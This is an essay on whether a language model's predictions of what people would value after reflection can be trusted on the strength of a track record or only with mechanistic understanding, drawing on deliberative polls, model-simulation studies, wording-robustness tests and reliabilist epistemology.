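# Mechanistic understanding versus track records as grounds for trusting predictions of what people would value after reflection

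## What is an extrapolated value prediction, and where does checking stop?

An extrapolated value prediction is a prediction of what a person or group would endorse if they knew more and reasoned better. People make small ones all the time. If a guest asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, the host may bring lemonade, guessing that the guest would ask for it after looking inside. This example comes from *Normative extrapolated volition*, an entry on LessWrong, a community site about rationality and AI. The entry traces the idea to older moral philosophy. Precursors include John Rawls and Nelson Goodman's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit together, and the ideal-advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which tie what is good for someone to what a better-informed version of that person would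 want.

Language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can now make such predictions for any person a user describes. Someone can ask a model what voters would think of a carbon tax after a weekend of study, or what humanity would think of its treatment of animals after a thousand years of reflection. The model will answer both questions equally fluently. Researchers can check the first answer by bringing voters together for a weekend of study and then asking them, but nobody can run a thousand years of reflection to check the second.

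### Fred and the two boxes

The standard example comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a superintelligent machine should aim at. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Giving him box A would honour his request but not help him, because he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his *volition*, and *extrapolating* it means working out what Fred would choose if he were better informed.

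The better-informed Fred differs from the real one by a single fact, so most people just say that the real Fred wants box B. Anyone who doubts it can tell Fred where the diamond is and watch what he does. This is an example of *mild idealization*, a small improvement in someone's knowledge or thinking, such as one missing fact or a weekend of discussion, whose result other people can observe.

Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and changes the question to what a benevolent AI's code should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. He would also have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. The different people Fred could become would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognize himself in any of those people. Yudkowsky's full proposal extends the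 exercise to all of humankind, thinking faster and growing up further together. This is *deep idealization*, an improvement so large that nobody can undergo it and report the result.

Yudkowsky's own scale, "distance", measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self. At short distance, the person readily agrees once the wish is explained. At medium distance, they agree only after extended education and argument, and at long distance, their present self finds the wish incomprehensible. Distance and observability usually rise together, but they are different. For example, ten years of study might lead to a conclusion that fits into one sentence and convinces the beginner at once, but an observer would still have had to wait ten years to learn what the conclusion was.

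### How far observation reaches

When a person is only missing a fact, checking a prediction of what they would want takes a minute, but the answer can still be unclear. Fred might refuse to consider that box B holds the diamond and still be indignant when he finds box A empty. Yudkowsky calls such a wish "muddled", and watching Fred more closely does not make it clearer.

The result of an hour's thought is nearly as easy to observe. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on research in which people's stated preferences were more stable when they had to consider trade-offs or other points of view. Its method uses a language model to guide people through this kind of reflection. An observer can record people's answers before and after, then compare a prediction with the later answers, but can't learn what the same person would have said after a different hour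 with different prompts, because the question is new to them only once.

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, is an established method for observing how a weekend of discussion changes people's views. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes its purpose as revealing what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on one such poll, America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for four days in September 2019. The voters received briefing papers vetted by experts with opposing views, talked in groups of about thirteen, and questioned panels of experts. Before and after, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. A control group of 844 people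 answered essentially the same questions without the papers or the discussions, so the researchers could separate the effect of the weekend from that of whatever else was in the news. The deliberators' policy views and their feelings about the other party became markedly less polarized. Researchers can also observe whether such changes last. The organizers went back to participants a year later and reported that the effects persisted, according to Ms. Magazine's *A Year-Long Experiment Attempted to See if Americans Can Agree on Politics* (2020).

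A weekend of deliberation can therefore change people's opinions, and it is short enough to test a model's predictions against. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave five language models the demographic profiles of the Dallas voters, a balanced briefing and the voters' questions. On five items about the opposing party, the real voters' hostility fell by 0.21 points on the ten-point scale. The personas played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Those played by three other models became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the voters did, and the fifth model's hardly changed. Some of the gap may arise because the voters spent their weekend talking, while the personas in the main test only read. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier polls, people who received information without discussion changed their opinions little or not at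 all. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) came closer to the real procedure by having simulated citizens debate in groups of six, and compared the results with a South Korean poll on two unfinished nuclear reactors. The simulation still failed to reproduce either the panel's starting opinions or the later changes.

A prediction also has to specify whose reflection it is about. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants in three large deliberative polls changed places relative to one another rather than just shifting together. A model could predict the group's average correctly and be wrong about most of its members. Yudkowsky expected something like this, and thought some wishes of a whole population might be far easier to predict than any one person's.

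Predictions about what people would value after years of study are slow to check, and the effects of study are hard to separate from other changes. Researchers can follow people through a decade of philosophy or medicine, but those people also age, marry and change jobs, and no one is going to randomly assign volunteers to ten years of thinking. Surveys do follow whole societies over such periods. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* uses sixteen questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American attitudes, to examine whether models can predict how values change. But surveys like this record drift in opinion, which reflects backlash and political mobilization as well as learning, and few people would say the public came to endorse every shift through better thinking. A prediction about twenty years of study also can't be checked for twenty years, by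 which time the model that made it will be long out of use.

No one can observe what improved minds would value after centuries of reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain. This "Galaxy Joe" wants a world full of intricate machines bouncing light off one another, but can explain why only through a wary comparison with happiness and an analogy to abstract jazz. Even if Galaxy Joe existed and reported back, the present-day Carlsmith could not tell whether it had seen something precious or gone wrong.

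Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", someone from today who would inspect the predicted result and reject it if it looked monstrous, but he sees that the judge might reject a good result. Many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. Their horror would have shown how much opinion had changed, but not that it had gone wrong. Elsewhere in the essay, he resolves to trust no design until he sees that it works. For deep idealization, it is unclear what would count as seeing that it works.

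Writers on the subject sometimes overlook this boundary. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog remarks in *Can AI do philosophy?* that what people would care about in certain counterfactual settings is verifiable. That is true for Fred and the voters in Dallas, but not for Galaxy Joe. According to the LessWrong entry, nobody can run the full extrapolation, but if a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI reported that you would not want to eat cows after long thought, you would have learned something about whether eating them is right. This inference depends on the AI being trustworthy and on having some way to establish that it is.

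### Terms

The *predictor* is the model that makes the prediction, such as GPT-5.1, and the *target* is the human reflection it predicts, such as the Dallas weekend. An *outcome track record* is the record of how often a predictor's answers matched what people later observed. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a small one. The researchers had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, play the members of groups deliberating about foreign policy. In five of six comparisons, a change to the scenario shifted the simulated groups' decisions in the same direction as the human groups' decisions. Track records also exist for choices made without added reflection. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, researchers asked GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves, and the model's choice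 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

*Mechanistic understanding* is knowledge of the steps by which a predictor produces its answers, whatever the source of that knowledge. Fred's boxes show how it differs from a track record. Suppose two programs predict which box people will want once they learn where the diamond is. A searching program works out what each person is after and which box contains it, while a switching program names whichever box the person did not ask for. If everyone in the test first asked for the wrong box, both programs score perfectly, and only someone who knows their steps can tell them apart.

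The switching program relies on a *shallow correlate*, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the tested cases but doesn't make it right. The program fails on the first person whose original guess was correct. That person is an *out-of-distribution case* for a program tested only on wrong guessers, meaning a case that differs in kind from those in its training or testing. Wali and Tayyab suspect a similar problem in GPT-5.1, though they infer it only from the model's answers and haven't examined its internal workings. They think the model uses a stereotype of the hostile partisan that is adequate for stating what a partisan thinks before the weekend but misleading about how the partisan will change.

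*Faithful reasoning* is written reasoning that reports the considerations that produced the answer. If the switching program printed "Fred wants the diamond, and the diamond is in B" next to its answer, the sentence would be true but the reasoning would be unfaithful. *Interpretability* is the study of a neural network's internal activity to find out what it computes. If the switching program were a neural network, a researcher might find activity that tracks the person's first request and then try *ablation*, which means disabling part of a network to see what that part contributes. If this disrupted the answers, the researcher would have good evidence of the switching rule before seeing the program's answer for anyone who guessed right.

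### Three separate questions

Discussions of extrapolated values tend to conflate three questions: whether the model computes what its users think it computes, whether human reflection works that way, and whether the result of reflection deserves any authority over what people do now. A good answer to one does not answer the others.

Even if researchers proved that a model predicts changes of opinion by weighing the arguments on each side, it could still be wrong about people. *Beyond Polarization* found that support voiced in the discussion strongly predicted how participants' opinions changed, especially when good reasons came with it. A model that considered only the reasons would therefore miss part of what changes people's minds. The values being predicted may also change. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that preferences form through interaction and shift over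 time.

Whether a prediction is correct is a separate question from whether it has authority. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She has a correct prediction and may know exactly how the book works on people, but she still has to decide whether to read it and whether to defer to the egoist she would become. That decision is a problem for moral philosophy, while the dispute about trust concerns the model and the human reflection it is supposed to predict.

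### The dispute

The strongest case for track records is that if a way of reasoning has outperformed its rivals on many kinds of questions with known answers, it is the best available guide to questions without known answers. People already trust one another this way, with little idea of how a brain arrives at a judgment. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan of this sort from the researcher Carl Shulman: build several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways, find out which does best on checkable problems in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then believe its answers to the uncheckable ones.

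Those who favor understanding reply that a track record covers only the cases somebody could check, and deep idealization begins where those cases end. Any number of predictors could agree on all of those cases and disagree beyond them, as the searching and switching programs do when someone guesses right. On this view, people can know which predictor to believe only if they know how the predictors work. Wei Dai is the best-known advocate of understanding first. His *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* distinguishes black-box from white-box designs for a philosophically competent AI. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a 2026 Forethought interview, Dai discusses whether people need to solve "metaphilosophy", the question of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, before they can trust AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future. One could also accept the objections to both sides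 and conclude that neither a record nor an understanding of the model would be enough.

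## What have models predicted correctly, and could shallow correlations explain it?

Language models predict fairly well what people prefer now, and they can often guess a person's view on one topic from that person's views on quite different ones. But very few studies compare their predictions with what people concluded after real reflection, and the models mostly did badly in those. Even when the predictions are right, two very different methods can produce the same answers.

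### Predictors A and B

An invented example shows how this can happen. A town council wants to switch off the street lamps from midnight to 5 a.m., and 40 percent of residents support the plan. Among better-educated people of similar age, income and politics, 60 percent support it. The council invites a sample of residents to a weekend of discussion, where they learn that the plan would lower their taxes, that the lamps kill large numbers of moths, and that burglaries did not increase in neighbouring towns that switched off their lamps. By Sunday evening, 55 percent of the participants support the plan.

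Predictor A estimates which of the three facts would be news to each resident and how much each fact would matter to them, given their concerns. It predicts 55 percent. Predictor B moves everyone towards the views of better-educated people like them. In earlier polls, a weekend of discussion closed about three quarters of the gap between people's views and those of their better-educated counterparts. The gap here is 20 points, so B adds 15 to the original 40 percent and also predicts 55 percent.

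B succeeds because better-educated residents read more about local affairs, so more of them already knew the three facts. Education is a shallow correlate of having already encountered the relevant considerations. B could be right for hundreds of weekends in a row, as long as the briefing papers contain what educated people already know.

Suppose the residents could think about the lamps for a century. They would go beyond the briefing papers and consider arguments that nobody in the town has made yet. Perhaps the night nurses would persuade most of the others that a town should be open to all its people at every hour, and support for the plan would fall to 20 percent. A could in principle predict this by working out what people would say next and who would find it convincing, though it might overlook an argument or misjudge its force. B could only predict that the whole gap would close instead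 of three quarters of it, which gives 60 percent. The two forecasts would then be 40 points apart, and the weekend's result gives no reason to prefer either.

A shorter experiment could distinguish A from B. If the council added a fact that no one in town knew to the briefing papers, A's forecast would change and B's would not. Comparing individual answers would also help. B predicts that two neighbours with the same profile will move towards the same point, so whichever liked the plan more on Friday will still like it more on Sunday. Participants in the polls that *Beyond Polarization* analysed did change order, so B in this simple form would fail this test. A real model could rely on subtler correlates than education, which would be harder to detect.

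### What people prefer now

The most careful test of present preferences is *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, by the economist Omar Abdel Haq and colleagues. They started from 28 short life stories and varied details such as income, hardship at work and age at death. Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans about which of two lives they would prefer. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about two thirds of the time.

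Part of the model's advantage is that it is more consistent than people. When respondents saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74 percent of the time. The economists estimated what people would choose without this noise. They estimate that, on average, 80 percent of people truly prefer the same life in a pair. GPT-5.4 would pick that life in an estimated 86 percent of pairs when it answers at once and 92 percent when it reasons first. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

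The economists' other results count against the idea that the model just picks whichever story sounds more like praise. They used the choices to calculate how much income people would trade for a longer life or an easier job. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, its implied trade-offs for both came within 50 percent of the human figures. A bias toward cheerful stories would not produce roughly the right trade-off between income and years of life. (Reasoning first improved the model's predictions of people's choices but made these trade-offs less accurate.) The model also can't have memorised the results, because the researchers collected its choices before the human results were public.

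However, GPT-5.4 predicted only the majority's choice well. Its predictions didn't get meaningfully better when the economists gave it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, or when they then added answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, work, risk and similar matters. This is a serious limit when predicting what a particular person would endorse after reflection, because reflection starts from that person's own concerns.

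Models do worse when they have to show who holds which view. Before its simulated debates, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* had six models answer eight policy questions as 640 invented South Koreans. The models' results differed from national surveys by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. In the main model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, every persona preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61 percent of real respondents. The personas also varied too little. When they filled in the original questionnaire, two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices almost half the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent of the time for two real people with the same profile.

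The same model identified which of two demographic groups favoured a policy more in 49 of 110 comparisons, no better than tossing a coin. Even predictor B needs information about what better-educated people think, and these personas would often have pointed it in the wrong direction. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, checked whether nine models' simulated opinions about content moderation and fact-checking were logically consistent and matched what the people concerned would expect. No model passed the full assessment, even with fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task).

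Researchers found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios, from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone, had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect. Schröder and colleagues (2025) describe and challenge this result in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, which includes an experiment with reworded scenarios, discussed below.

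### What people think about other topics

Predicting someone's view on a new topic is harder than predicting a popular choice, because the model has to infer it from other information about the person. Much of the earlier research made this easy by giving models the person's answers to very similar questions. For example, it takes little insight to guess that someone who wants stricter gun laws also wants background checks.

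Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, removed this help. They asked 376 Americans how far they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of subjects. They then gave GPT-4o one statement with an answer and had it predict the same person's answer to another, for every pair of statements and every possible answer. The resulting estimates of how strongly each pair of attitudes goes together had a correlation of 0.77 with the associations in the survey. When Ma and Powell kept only pairs with little similarity in meaning, as measured by a separate OpenAI model, the correlation was still 0.72.

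GPT-4o could also predict individuals' answers. Given eight of a person's answers on dissimilar subjects, it predicted the exact answer on a five-point scale 42 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right 29 percent of the time, and a statistical model that Ma and Powell trained on the survey itself was right 46 percent of the time. GPT-4o had not seen the survey, but its improvement over guessing was about three quarters as large as the statistical model's.

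This is good evidence that GPT-4o does more than match similar words, but it doesn't show that the model works like predictor A. In Ma and Powell's sample, Americans who want the government to prioritize climate change also tend to think that more guns are bad for society, with a correlation of 0.58. These opinions share few words but tend to be held by the same political camp, so a model that infers a person's camp from one answer and uses it to predict the other will do well without considering any reason for either view. GPT-4o's errors fit this explanation. Most real associations were weak or moderate, while its estimates clustered near the extremes, as if people held all of their camp's opinions. Political camp could also stop being a useful guide during long reflection, when people reconsider why those opinions belong together.

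Models have also predicted how people respond to experiments. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* cites a finding that GPT-4's predictions of the effects in social science experiments correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, discussing a 2026 study in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, describes such predictions as surprisingly good but warns against treating prediction as understanding. Predicting experimental effects is closer to predicting what people would value after reflection, because many experiments show people something new and measure how their answers change. But the changes usually follow a short message or a single altered detail, and the experimenters seldom wait for people to think it over.

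### What people think after reflection

The idea of predicting reflection predates today's language models. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Owain Evans and colleagues proposed collecting many quick judgments, which are easy to collect, to help predict slow ones that can take a person hours. They tried this on tasks such as judging whether political statements were true, but concluded that their dataset had serious limitations. Their report is now mainly useful as an early statement of the problem and a warning about how hard it is to gather the data.

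Few studies since then have compared a model's predictions with what real people said after receiving information or discussing the issue. Two of them were discussed above. Wali and Tayyab's simulation of the Dallas weekend mostly failed, while Zhu and colleagues' simulation of groups discussing foreign policy was more successful. *DeliberationBench* also uses deliberative polls, but to judge how models influence their users' opinions, not how well they predict them.

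The South Korean nuclear poll gives the most detailed comparison. The researchers built 498 simulated citizens from the survey records of real respondents and matched the group to the real panel's opinions, sex and age. Among real participants who took a side, 57.0 percent initially wanted to resume building the two reactors, compared with 59.3 percent after they had studied the issue and 59.2 percent after three days of deliberation. The simulated citizens' initial support ranged from 29 to 89 percent across the six models. Reading summaries of both sides' arguments moved the simulated citizens towards halting construction in five of the six models, while the real panel had moved slightly towards resuming it. After the simulated debates, a majority favoured halting in all six models.

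The debates made little difference to the final level of support, which was never more than 9 points from the level in a control condition where each simulated citizen saw only its own earlier statements. The simulated citizens also didn't treat arguments as an open-minded participant would. When the researchers gave them an argument against their current position and labelled it as their own earlier statement, 81 to 93 percent switched sides. In every model, fewer switched when the label named another participant than when there was no label.

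When the researchers asked directly, without assigning a role, all six models correctly answered from memory that the panel in the real poll had recommended resuming construction. Someone who tested the models this way would have recorded six correct predictions. The researchers repeated the simulation with an invented name for the plant, in case the memorized result had distorted it, but no model came more than 2 points closer to the real result.

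The test has weaknesses. Three rounds of written debate involve less deliberation than three days with experts and moderators, and the real panel's total moved so little that a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than every model. All of these recent studies also had models play the participants. A model might do better as an outside forecaster, estimating the result of a deliberative poll held after its training ended. That would be a fairer test of predictions about what people would value after reflection, but none of these studies included it.

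### Forecasts of changing values

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, by Max Ghenis, uses the passage of time in place of reflection. Ghenis gave models past results from the General Social Survey and had them predict later ones. In the cleanest test, GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, predicted the results for 2024. According to *Simulating Values*, a chapter of Ghenis's online book, its average error was 4.8 percentage points. Continuing each trend in a straight line gave an error of 7.2 points, and predicting the historical average gave 10.6.

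These results suggest some skill, but the study's quality is low. The preprint stops after describing its methods and has question marks where its citations should be. It gives the number of survey questions as sixteen but lists seventeen. The book chapter reports a 2.2-fold improvement over extrapolation, but that is the improvement over the historical average. The improvement over straight-line extrapolation is only 1.5-fold. The two texts also give survey figures that are hard to reconcile. In the chapter, acceptance of same-sex relations fell from 72 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2024, but the preprint gives 62 percent for 2021, ten points below the chapter's figure for the following year. The survey had also moved from in-person interviews to mostly online questionnaires, which may account for some of the drop reported in the chapter.

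GPT-4o also made its worst prediction about that drop. It predicted that acceptance would rise from 62 to 69 percent, which was off by 14 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 7. The chapter nevertheless predicts 80 percent acceptance in 2100, with a range of 69 to 91.

Ghenis's argument for such long forecasts resembles predictor B, with income in place of education. Acceptance of same-sex relations is 24 points higher among high-income Americans than among low-income Americans. Ghenis treats this gap as a guide to how everyone's values might change if AI made society much richer. This approach has the same limit as B, because it can't predict any view that today's rich don't already hold. Ghenis acknowledges that the correlation doesn't show income causes the difference.

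### Drifting towards the model's own view

A model could also move everyone towards one set of opinions without having any better-educated group in view. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared two ways for a model to vote on someone's behalf. As a delegate, the model predicts how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimates how well off a "yes" or a "no" would leave the person in the short and the long term. In one version, the model gives each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers add up the scores with the formula

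$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the score for period $t$. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. If it is small, the first years decide the vote.

The researchers also recorded each model's default, meaning its vote when it had no assigned voter. On contested issues, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards this default. Agreement with it rose from 63 to 83 percent for GPT-4o and from 57 to 72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and the smaller GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku also shifted. Support for more immigration, averaged over the four models, rose from 59 to 92 percent. Votes for Republican voters moved most, with agreement rising from 19 to 62 percent. Agreement for Democrats fell from 92 to 86 percent, so the models were not just repeating the default for everyone.

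The researchers also used five issues on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. On these, the same procedure generally moved votes towards the experts' position, which was also the models' default. The results on the contested issues suggest that the models tend to move votes towards their own default positions, which happened to match the experts' on these five issues. Someone who checked only these five could therefore conclude that the models had correctly predicted what voters would want if they were better informed.

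This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o invented all 100 voters, so no real person's later views could confirm or refute the trustee's votes. Estimating what would be good for someone is also different from predicting what they would come to endorse. But the study shows how a model's agreement with well-informed opinion on settled questions can hide a bias that appears only on open ones.

### When the wording changes

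One way to look for shallow correlations is to change a question's wording without changing its meaning. If the answer changes, the model was responding to something that should not matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model decides which group of people will survive. Earlier research had found that models' choices partly matched human preferences, such as the preference for saving more lives. Oh and Demberg found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was alone enough to often reverse the models' choices.

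Oh and Demberg also found a flaw in the earlier dataset. Characteristics such as age and fitness were unevenly distributed between the two labels, so a model that just tended to answer "Case 1" could appear to have moral preferences. When they balanced the dataset, some of these preferences disappeared and the models seemed to be choosing at random. Those models were old, among them Meta's Llama 2, but GPT-5.4's answers in the life-story study also depended on which story came first. When it answered without reasoning, this effect was five times as strong as in people and went in the opposite direction. The economists could correct for it because they had varied the order.

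Everyday dilemmas are a more realistic test. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 judged each post and eleven versions of it rewritten by another model. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 percent of the verdicts, about as many as changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3 percent, although two reviewers checked a sample of 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the underlying conflict.

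In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him, and Claude described him as paternalistic.

The form of the request affected the verdicts even more than the story did. Asking for an explanation before the verdict rather than after changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. When the researchers gave the models no instructions, the share of responses that blamed only the narrator fell from 38 to 9 percent.

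The study doesn't show how people would have reacted to the rewritten posts, and people are also sensitive to how someone tells a story. A man who insists that he did nothing wrong may give readers a reason to think less of him. But a prediction of what someone would endorse after long reflection shouldn't depend on whether the user or a third party describes the problem, or on whether the explanation comes first. If it does, the model is probably not working through the considerations the way predictor A would.

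### When the meaning changes

Schröder and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the wording barely changes but the meaning does. For example, changing one word can turn returning a wallet into stealing one. They made small edits of this kind to 30 of the moral scenarios from the earlier research and collected new ratings from people and models. People's ratings changed with the meaning, while the models' ratings stayed much closer to their original ones. The models also disagreed with one another about the new versions. The earlier correlation of 0.95 was therefore a poor guide to how models would judge scenarios that only looked familiar.

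One of the models they tested was Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 further trained on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data, mostly better than psychologists' specialized models did, and still did well when the researchers changed the story around a task. Binz and colleagues concluded that it could simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

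Wei Liu and Nai Ding challenged this conclusion in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). Among other changes, they replaced a task's instructions with an order to give one particular answer every time. A person would follow the new order, but Centaur often kept choosing as people had in the original experiment. It seems to have learned patterns in the sequences of answers that let it predict well without understanding the task. For example, people in a gambling task often repeat a choice that has just won, and a model can learn this from the record of earlier rounds without reading the rules.

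Centaur is the closest real parallel to the problem with predictor B. It had an excellent record, including on tasks somewhat different from those in its training, but that it could predict well without the instructions was not evident from its record. Critics discovered this by constructing a case in which following the instructions and continuing the pattern would lead to different answers. They could do this because they knew what a person would do when told to press one key. Nobody knows what people would value after a century of reflection, so no one could use the same method there.

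### How strong is the case for shallowness?

Ma and Powell's result is compatible with these experiments because the two kinds of study measure different things. Ma and Powell showed that GPT-4o can predict which American attitudes go together, even when the statements have little in common, including their wording. Schröder and colleagues showed that models can misjudge a new scenario because its wording resembles that of a familiar one. A model could easily predict public opinion in detail and still misjudge an altered scenario.

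The simplest sceptical explanation, that models only match similar words, is therefore wrong for at least some predictions. It also doesn't fit the life-story results, where GPT-5.4 came close to people's trade-offs between income and longevity. Predictor B could still explain both results. A model that knows how political camp, education and typical preferences relate to opinions will predict surveys well without working out how someone would respond to an argument they have never heard. In the few tests that came closer to this, which compared models with people who had studied and discussed an issue, the models usually failed.

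Despite this, models could still work like predictor A. A capable model might use shortcuts for quick survey answers and reason carefully when a question calls for it, just as people do. It might also use both methods at once, filling gaps in its reasoning with its knowledge of typical opinions. We can't tell from the existing studies how much each method contributes, because hardly any varied the arguments people encountered while keeping everything else about those people the same.

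### Do newer models do better?

Larger models predict present preferences better than smaller ones, but it is less clear that newer models improve on older ones. In the life-story study, GPT-4.1 and o3, both from 2025, did about as well as GPT-5.4, while the smaller GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini did worse. Ma and Powell tested only GPT-4o and had it answer immediately, so they may have underestimated what a model can do when it reasons first.

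So far, reasoning has not solved the problem of wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that write out long chains of thought before answering: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude. Overall, these models changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts. QwQ-32B changed its verdicts most often, even though it frequently reconsidered its conclusions.

The rewording experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so some of their specific findings may be out of date. The South Korean comparison is the most recent test of reflection. Its six models included GPT-6-sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1, and all six failed. But the researchers switched off the models' reasoning, and most of the six were smaller or cheaper than the best models now available. We still don't know how well the strongest models would predict a real deliberative poll if they had time to reason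 and could not have read the result.

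## Can a track record alone justify trust beyond the cases it covers?

Suppose a future model correctly predicts the results of two hundred deliberative weekends in a row, and nobody knows how. Someone then asks it what humanity would think about eating animals after a thousand years of reflection. The two hundred successes are good evidence that the model will be right about the next weekend. They are evidence that it is right about the thousand years of reflection only if the two cases are alike in the ways the model's method depends on, and testing it on more weekends can't show whether they are.

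### Judging a method by its results

People often rely on methods they don't understand. They can know there is a chair in the room without having a theory of vision. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, explains why this is reasonable. It holds that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, one that tends to yield true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck.

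Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, extend this theory to computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that scientists can still be justified in believing a simulation's results if they have reasons to think it reliable, whereas Goldman's original theory requires only that the process be reliable. Such reasons can come from testing the simulation against its own equations and against the world, from agreement among differently built simulations, from a history of successes and failures, and from expert judgment, though they consider expert judgment weak by itself.

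Not all of these are available for a language model that predicts what people would value after reflection. Engineers can check whether a weather simulation solves the equations of the atmosphere correctly, but nobody has equations for reflection. Agreement among models is also limited evidence, since all six models in the South Korean comparison agreed and were wrong. Trust in the model's predictions therefore depends mostly on its history of successes and failures.

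Medicine offers a practical argument for trusting a track record without an explanation. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Alex John London criticizes health professionals for overestimating their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervaluing statistical methods that often do better. London has also argued that patients would suffer if doctors insisted on systems they could understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, and treatments based on plausible theories have sometimes harmed people, so a careful trial is usually better evidence than an explanation. The same argument could apply to values, since theories of how people change their minds are hardly better than theories of disease.

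But London argues that regulators should approve a system only for the specific tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for specific illnesses. London gives the example of a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as at lower risk of dying than other patients. This was correct for the hospitals that supplied the data, because doctors there sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The network had a sound record of predicting deaths among patients treated this way, but its ratings would have been disastrously wrong as a guide to who could safely go without treatment.

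Reliabilists accept a similar condition. Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. If an espresso machine has made a thousand good cups, that is no evidence that it will work on another country's voltage. So neither argument supports trusting a prediction of what people would value after a thousand years of reflection unless someone can show that it resembles the predictions already tested.

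### Why more successes may not help

Probability theory makes the difficulty precise. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that the model weighs considerations as people would, $B$ the hypothesis that it uses a shortcut like the one in the street-lamp example, and $E$ its record so far. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after seeing the record:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

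If both methods would have produced the same two hundred successes, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who initially thought the shortcut was three times as likely as the other method should still think so.

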